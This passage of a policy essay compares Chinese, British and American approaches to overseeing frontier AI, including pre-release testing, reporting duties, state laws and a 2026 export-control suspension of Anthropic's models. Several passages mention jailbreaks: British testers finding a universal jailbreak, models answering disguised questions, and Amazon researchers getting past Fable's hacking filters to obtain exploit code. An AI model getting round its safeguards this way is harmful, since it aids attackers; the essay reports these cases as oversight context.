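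Many of the officials' questions are about politics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. If the officials dislike the answers, Heron adjusts the model and they test it again. An employee of a real Hangzhou company said this took months. The whole process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*.

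The procedure kept changing, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, for example about whether provincial officials ran their own tests or just forwarded the documents to Beijing.

### What the content tests look for

Heron's own tests follow TC260-003, a technical document published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 are violations of other people's rights, unreliable answers in fields such as medicine, and commercial violations such as copyright infringement.

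The main tests have numerical pass marks:

- Training data: staff check at least 4,000 random samples by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
- Answers: the chatbot answers at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- Questions it should refuse: it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- Questions it should answer: it must refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample.

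The last test stops Heron from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The test's questions have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot must discuss these subjects acceptably.

The pass marks are averages, which can hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about any one political risk. If Heron's chatbot got all 50 wrong and the others right, it would score about 97.5%. The refusal test has the same problem, since it needs only 20 questions on a risk out of 500, and the chatbot can wrongly answer 25 of the 500 (5%) and still pass.

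The tests also consist of simple questions and answers. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, points out that they do not require anyone to try to trick the model, so a chatbot could refuse a direct question but answer a disguised one. The officials' tests may be tougher. NetEase, which sells help with these filings, advises developers to prepare at least 5,000 questions and reach a refusal rate of 97%.

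TC260-003 has one sentence on the kind of danger that worried Biden's drafters. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. Suppose Heron's chatbot could help a novice plan a dangerous virus, as Tamarack's could. A tester might discover this while asking about terrorism, but could also complete every required test without asking about viruses.

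A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark for answers, but its main requirements omit the sentence about extreme dangers. TC260 discusses such dangers in a separate AI safety framework, first published in 2024, but that framework is guidance. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

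### Whether a filing is a licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, disagree about how close China's filing system comes to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang says lawyers have observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local officials, without obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a filing until the model satisfied them.

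The wording of the rules supports Zhang. Article 17 of the Interim Measures borrows its filing procedure from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Permits are dealt with separately, in Article 23. But the lawyers' accounts of what officials do support Sheehan. Heron cannot safely launch until officials accept its filing, so for a public chatbot the filing works as permission. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. But the government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot work out how many companies gave up.

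This permission covers much less than the licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier developers. Heron doesn't need it to train a model, use one internally or offer one abroad. Heron may also not need new permission for a much better version of the same model. ChinaTalk notes that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 appear under a single entry. Officials could therefore examine a modest chatbot and never receive a filing for its more capable successor. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't clearly define what counts as an important update.

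The number of filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 by August 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025. The latest count, from the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on already filed models, which go through a lighter procedure. These totals include many products that are not frontier models.

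China's rules are still interim. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law but had no national law devoted to AI yet.

### The British white paper and Bletchley

*A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, a white paper published by the British government in March 2023, gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate new law. The medicines regulator would deal with software that reads scans, and the data protection regulator with the misuse of personal information. This made sense for particular uses of AI, but it left no regulator responsible for checking a general-purpose model before its release.

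The government tried to fill that gap with expertise instead of legal powers. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, which recruited researchers from leading laboratories and universities. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

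The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models might cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release. Neither agreement was binding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

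### What access the companies gave

The companies and the institute soon had to agree on what "access" meant. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and how it would report the results. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had allowed some testing before release, but that OpenAI and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

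Within two months, Anthropic had given the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the model's release in June 2024. That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude and OpenAI's o1.

By 2025, AI companies were giving the British testers more than early copies of their models. OpenAI let them attack its defences against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave them unpublished details of those defences and versions of the models trained without the usual refusals, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave them prototypes of its filters, and they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests.

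Section 4.2 of Biden's order would have given officials a description of such safeguards and the company's own test results. The British testers could themselves try to break the safeguards, which is a better way to find out whether they work.

The institute gave up some of its freedom to inform the public in exchange for this access. In May 2024, it reported that all the models in one round of tests were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, but it did not name them, so a bank or hospital could not use the results to choose between chatbots. Officials may have judged that companies would stop cooperating if they expected public embarrassment.

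Companies could also choose when to share their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told Time that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google denied this. The institute had no legal power to demand the model earlier.

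Sunak's ministers said in February 2024 that the most capable systems would probably need binding rules eventually. The Labour government elected that July promised legislation on developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### Four questions about the three systems

| | China | Executive Order 14110 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer tell the government? | Yes, before it opens a chatbot to the public | Yes, once it plans a training run above the threshold | No |
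| Does the government test the model? | Yes, through accounts the company provides | Not under the reporting duty, though the AI Safety Institute tested some models by agreement | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Can it refuse a release? | In practice yes, for public services | No | No |
| What is it looking for? | Mainly political and other forbidden content | Help with weapons and hacking, self-replication, and poor security | Help with weapons and hacking, loss of control, and weak safeguards |

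The order's reporting duty began earlier in a model's development than China's and covered models that were never released. Heron would have had nothing to file for such models under China's system, so the order does not fall midway between the other two on every question.

The American and British governments worried about much the same dangers, and their AI safety institutes worked in much the same way. At CSIS, Buchanan described a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco where institutes or equivalent bodies from ten countries discussed common technical standards. Unlike the British system, the American order required companies to report to the government in addition to the voluntary testing. An American official could therefore have learned about a large training run from a company that had refused to let anyone test the resulting model, while a British official had no right to require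 such a report.

None of the three governments had combined compulsory reporting, its own testing and the power to refuse approval to address the dangers in section 4.2. China's powers came closest, but the tests it required mostly covered other subjects.

### What each side of the American debate can learn

Advocates of licensing can cite China against the claim that checks before release will cripple an industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's R1 placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier" in early 2025, about a year and a half after the Interim Measures took effect. Chinese companies could evidently develop strong models while officials checked their chatbots.

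But the Chinese system restricts developers much less than a frontier licence would. They can train without permission, use a model internally while they wait, and often update it without filing again. Licensing every new frontier model would cause more delay. If each licence took two to five months, an American company that releases several models a year might have two or three awaiting approval at once. The Chinese example is better evidence for checking a company's first public product than for reviewing every new model.

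Opponents of licensing can cite China as a warning about how officials use a power to refuse approval. Chinese officials openly use their tests to control what chatbots say about politics, and Cruz feared that American guidance on bias would become a way to police speech. The First Amendment would make a system like China's very hard to defend in an American court, though it would protect less against quiet pressure on a company that needed a licence. Advocates would need a law that listed the dangers a regulator could consider and excluded political opinions. The British government made a similar exclusion in 2025, when it said its renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

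Britain's experience supports the drafters' belief that companies will cooperate with officials who know something useful. But because testing is voluntary, the developer decides when the testers see a model and what to do about their findings, and a rival that refuses to take part can release its model sooner.

The United States also had a better chance than Britain of making compulsory testing work, provided Congress gave officials the power. Britain was home to Google DeepMind, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were American companies that could have delayed their British launches if they disliked a compulsory test, and they could not have given up the American market as easily.

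## What survived the revocation of January 2025

Order 14110 was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148. The list puts it between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section of Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but doesn't mention AI.

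Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179: earlier AI policies had acted as barriers to innovation, and American AI had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order directed three presidential advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

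The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) more bluntly accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said Trump was keeping a promise to revoke the order. It named no company that had delayed or dropped a product. The charge looks exaggerated as a criticism of section 4.2, which required little paperwork, but it is easier to defend as a criticism of the whole order.

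### What a signature could undo

Whether work done under the order survived depended largely on its legal form. The revocation withdrew Biden's instructions to officials, but it did not change the Defense Production Act and could not by itself cancel a finished regulation. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the reporting duty and the unfinished rules stopped that day. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected completed work to stay in place unless agencies replaced it.

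| Product of the order | Legal form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Demand for information under the Defense Production Act | Stopped on 20 January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule, and rule for cloud companies | Proposed regulations | Work under the order stopped before either bound anyone |
| H-1B visa rule | Final regulation | Stayed in force, though Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new petitions in September 2025 |
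| OMB's memoranda on agencies' own AI | Binding instructions to agencies | OMB replaced both in April 2025 and kept most of the safeguards |
| NIST's guides to generative AI and secure development | Voluntary guidance | Stayed available |
| NIST's guide to misuse of large models (AI 800-1) | Draft guidance | Remained a draft |
| AI Safety Institute | Office set up by the Commerce Department | Continued as CAISI, with its company agreements |
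| White House AI Council | Body created by the order | Lost its legal basis |
| Screening of DNA orders | Condition on research funding | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | President's instruction to agencies | Went into a general review of Biden's security memoranda |
| NTIA's study of open weights, and other reports | Finished documents | Nothing to repeal |
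| Companies' testing and safety policies | Mostly voluntary | Continued where companies chose |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that the repeal had little substantive effect because agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks. This is true of the studies and guidance, but the reporting duty was ongoing. It mattered most when developers trained larger models, and Grok-3 passed the reporting threshold just as the duty ended.

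The visa rule suggests that the drafters could have made reporting harder to undo by requiring it in a final regulation. To repeal one, officials normally have to propose the change and take comments, which takes time and can lead to a lawsuit. But BIS didn't propose its reporting rule until September 2024, too late to protect it from the Congressional Review Act. That law lets a new Congress cancel regulations from the last months of the old one by simple majority, and in 2025 it covered rules finished since about August 2024. To avoid this, BIS would have had to finish its rule within about nine months of the order's signing. Even then, a hostile administration could have kept the rule and never enforced it.

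### Chief AI officers and high-impact systems

The rules for agencies' own use of AI changed less than Trump's language suggested. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares Biden's OMB memoranda with Trump's. Biden's OMB had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and at least 57 had done so by July 2024. Trump's OMB kept the post, the council the officers sit on, and the public lists of what each agency uses AI for.

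The Biden memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. The new one combines them as "high-impact AI". A benefits agency that wants software to help decide who gets a payment must still test the software first, assess its likely effects in writing, monitor it afterwards and let a human intervene. An agency can still exempt a system from some of these safeguards, but it must now disclose the waiver publicly.

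Other changes loosened the rules. The new list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The deadline for agencies to comply moved from December 2024 to April 2026. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) says chief AI officers should be "change agents and AI advocates" instead of "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An official whose job is to promote a technology may be slower to switch it off, so the officers may not do the same work even though their post survived.

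### Buchanan's prediction

Six weeks before the revocation, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity". In the CSIS interview, he said the two administrations would probably disagree about how AI applied to some domestic agencies, but he was "quite confident" that they agreed on the importance of a single technical standard. He also expected his successors to want data centres in the United States, skilled people, safe systems, and AI available to the national security agencies.

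Several of Biden's aims survived. He signed an order on data centres on 14 January 2025, and Trump revoked it that July, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* record. But Trump's revoking order also sought to build data centres quickly, partly on federal land. His AI Action Plan, published the same day, supported open models, much as NTIA had, and assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework.

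Buchanan expected disagreement over the rules for domestic agencies, but those survived fairly well, while the one new legal duty on frontier developers disappeared on Trump's first day in office. Someone counting products would say his prediction came true, but for a company such as Tamarack the change was nearly total, because everything that remained was optional. A single standard also proved harder to agree on than Buchanan expected. Trump wanted one too, but his administration spent much of the next two years trying to stop the states from setting their own.

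### Reporting moves to the states

California's legislature passed a bill to regulate the largest models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
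| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish similar documents; report serious incidents; pay for a yearly independent audit |
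| What it adds to Biden's order | Publication, protection for whistleblowers, and fines for breaking one's own framework | Registration with the state, and an office that can write detailed rules | Outside checks on what developers claim |

The New York dates and revenue figure come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and New York raises the cap to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual sales, so bad publicity may worry it more. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

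The California, New York and Illinois laws all draw on section 4.2 of the order. California's law uses the order's threshold in almost the same words, and the main dangers it covers are largely the same. It counts later training as well as the main run toward the threshold. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws substantially identical to California's.

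Suppose Tamarack, with sales of $2 billion, releases a model in California in 2027 that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Under Biden's order, it would have reported the results of its virus tests confidentially to the Commerce Department. Under SB 53, Tamarack publishes a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model and says how far outside evaluators took part. It can leave out details that would endanger the public or reveal trade secrets. Roughly every three months, it also sends the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which is the law's closest equivalent to the order's confidential reports.

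If Tamarack commits in its own framework not to release a model that helps novices plan a virus, and then releases one, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. The same release would be lawful under a vaguer framework. Bullock cites xAI as an example of a company that complies with only a bare, general description of its safety measures.

SB 53 has gaps that the order did not. It doesn't require Tamarack to announce a training run in advance, or owners of computing clusters or cloud companies to report anything. It counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. It also shares the order's weakness with efficient models. The 10²⁶ threshold was still law in California when McCandlish criticised it in December 2026, almost two years after Biden's order was revoked.

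The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The registration requirement she kept resembles the national registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, but it covers only one state and a handful of companies.

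Under the other two laws, officials mostly have to believe what developers write. Illinois tries to address this with audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and doubts that Illinois can prevent this, because the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. He thinks a federal regulator could do much better.

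### Federal preemption

Trump's allies wanted Congress to preempt, or override, most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate removed such a provision from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, and in December congressional leaders left another out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*.

Trump then turned to an executive order. Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override the states' own, less than a year after Trump had ended the existing federal reporting duty.

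*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law could override measures like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. The general objection is sound. A president needs Congress to abolish a state's law, just as Biden needed Congress to create a licensing system. An agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only if a statute gives it that power.

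The pressure had some effect anyway. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety documents and undergo audits, and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of models. This could remove all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have removed California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).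 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bullock wanted the federal half of the draft but thought the preemption made it worse than nothing. Courts had never interpreted "specifically regulating" in such a law, and he expected them to read it as covering more than the three frontier statutes. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block a release.

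In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which laws qualified, and a company could reasonably dispute whether a faster incident report makes up for a weaker audit. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and no court had struck down a frontier law. California's was in force, and the other two were weeks from taking effect.

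### Was an executive order too fragile?

The revocation seems to make an obvious case against using an executive order. Companies that had to report knew the next president could end the requirement, so they had little reason to build expensive systems to comply with it. Officials who hoped to learn from several years of reports got less than 15 months. Buchanan believed the most dangerous models would arrive after Biden left office, and if so, the reporting requirement had to outlast the administration to serve its purpose.

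The reply is that Biden could not have gotten a statute instead, so a reporting duty that lasted 15 months was better than none. Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI even after Mythos had alarmed both parties. The CBS News article *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September 2026 some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

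It is also partly true that an executive order can build institutions that later administrations keep. CAISI and the chief AI officers survived a president who had campaigned against the order. Bullock argues that the government needs years to develop the expertise for serious regulation, so starting in 2023 had value even if the first rules did not last. But an institution without a statute can survive in name and still lose much of its usefulness. CAISI has had a tiny budget, a series of directors and a long period in which it said nothing publicly about its findings.

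The state laws are harder to credit to the order, because neither the 10²⁶ threshold nor the idea of a safety framework began with Biden. The order probably gave the threshold credibility and gave legislators a definition to start from, but California might well have passed a similar law without it.

Statutes are also vulnerable to politics. Colorado replaced its act before the main duties took effect, and one federal law could remove all three frontier statutes. But Trump ended Biden's order in an afternoon, while his allies have failed for more than a year to get preemption through Congress. That difference matters a great deal for duties that companies do not want. An order's fragility is therefore a strong reason not to rely on one for long, but only a weak reason not to issue one while Congress does nothing.

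Drafting files from California and New York could show whether legislators worked from the order or from the companies' own policies, and compliance records could show whether developers reused anything they had built for BIS's January 2024 survey. The next change of president will be another test. If the new president again discards the federal arrangements while the state laws continue, the drafters' hope of laying a foundation by executive order will look much less realistic. If Congress gives CAISI a statute and a budget before then, an office that began under Biden's order will have lasted long enough to become permanent.

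## Whether reports are enough without a power to stop a release

In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the government would use the Defense Production Act to learn about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS sent its compulsory survey on January 26. A year after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce said that companies had told it their red-team test results and their plans to train powerful models.

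The duty did produce reports, but nobody in the government or the companies is known to have said that one led to a delay, a change in a model or a demand for better safeguards. The reports may still have had effects that the public can't see, since the Defense Production Act restricts their publication and officials could have called a chief executive privately. There may also have been little to alarm anyone, since few if any models in use in 2024 had passed the threshold.

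### The rule that BIS never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presents the rule as a way to assess abilities relevant to defence.

Suppose Tamarack had planned to start a large training run in June 2025. It would have emailed BIS by 15 April, listing everything above the thresholds that it planned to do before 15 October. BIS would have replied with questions, and Tamarack would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

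In the Federal Register text, BIS also cleared up some confusion about how to count compute. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and "training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

The timetable would have suited a study of the industry better than a decision about a release. If Tamarack finished training in late August, tested the model and put it on sale in mid-September, it would have answered the April and July questions before testing the model. The next notice was due on 15 October. With 30 days to answer the questions that followed, Tamarack could have waited until mid-November to send BIS its alarming virus results, two months after customers got the model.

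BIS said officials would use the information to judge whether to support the development of particular kinds of model, whether a model was reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether companies needed better protection against theft and misuse. These purposes fit the Defense Production Act, but BIS proposed no procedure for cases where a report made officials want to stop a release.

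BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, questioned the use of computing thresholds. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order, and his administration did not replace it.

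### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing its leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI later judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in discovering flaws was less clear.

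No federal law required Anthropic to report the model or hold it back. California's SB 53 was in force, but it gave state officials no power to stop a release. A less careful company could have put a similar model on sale.

People in Washington were soon discussing an "FDA for AI", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, feared that officials would hold up models to extract political concessions, for instance by making a company explain why its model disagreed with federal policy. The institute preferred CAISI's voluntary tests, which several more laboratories had agreed to that week. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged him to make testing mandatory.

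The White House's May draft proposed a voluntary review in which developers could have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leaders from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had phoned him that morning, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly still wanted the order signed.

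Five days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI. They argued that if a dangerous model appeared while officials had no settled procedure, officials would improvise one under political pressure, which was "a recipe for overreach". The Commerce Department improvised a procedure 17 days after that warning.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The main change cut the review from 90 days to 30.

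Suppose Tamarack has a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Under the text published by the White House, the company can ask whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide. The order sets no compute threshold. It also leaves out biological weapons, so a model that could help a novice make a virus but is poor at hacking would not qualify.

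If the model qualifies, Tamarack can give the government access for up to 30 days. It then releases the model to "trusted partners" it has chosen with officials. A bank or a water company might use this early access to repair its systems. The public launch comes later, and the order sets no date for it.

Tamarack can decline all of these steps. Section 3(c) also rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence. This protects developers less than it seems to, because officials can still use other laws, and Section 5 of the order expressly preserves departments' existing powers. When Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, it acted against the spirit of the order but probably did not break it.

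The NYU Stern centre read section 3(c) as ruling out an FDA for AI, but thought the benchmark would give a later mandatory system a better foundation than Biden's order did. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* also saw the beginnings of a licensing regime, and called the order a mistake for that reason. Both are probably right about the benchmark, because Biden's officials would have received results from tests that each company had designed for itself, and might have struggled to compare them. A common test makes comparison much easier, though this one covers only one danger.

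### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June forbidding it to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was switching off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way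 to check users' nationality as they logged in.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export a particular item, without first proposing a rule or taking comments. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to continue providing foreign users with a service it had started three days earlier. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

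Answering a foreigner's question probably doesn't count as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is an export to that person's country, but a Fable user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, partly because an answer that helps with a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

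The Harvard essay is more sceptical and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. It would still have to explain why it supported a ban on foreign nationals from every country by citing a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

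The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

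If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but other laboratories could check the claim by running the same prompts. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce's letter contained no technical finding that others could check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the ban, which did not reassure people who suspected it was revenge.

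Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to help with tests, prompt warnings about serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

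In 2023, Samuel Hammond predicted that officials who were alarmed enough would use the Defense Production Act to block a release. Officials later used a different existing law, which would not stop every dangerous model. The directive shut Fable down worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If Tamarack checked its customers' passports, it could keep serving Americans, including one planning an attack. If it had already published the weights, an exception for widely available software might exempt the model from the rules.

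### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

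The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that these events amounted to licensing. Its author, Adam Conner, argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He concedes that no single step created this system. In his view, OpenAI did not need a formal order because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

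Conner's organisation is close to the Democrats, but others agreed with him. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendlier to Republicans, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. The journalist Timothy Lee had wondered whether officials were singling out Anthropic, and in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) he took the news about OpenAI as his answer.

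| Intervention | What officials relied on | Could the company lawfully refuse? | What it had to satisfy |
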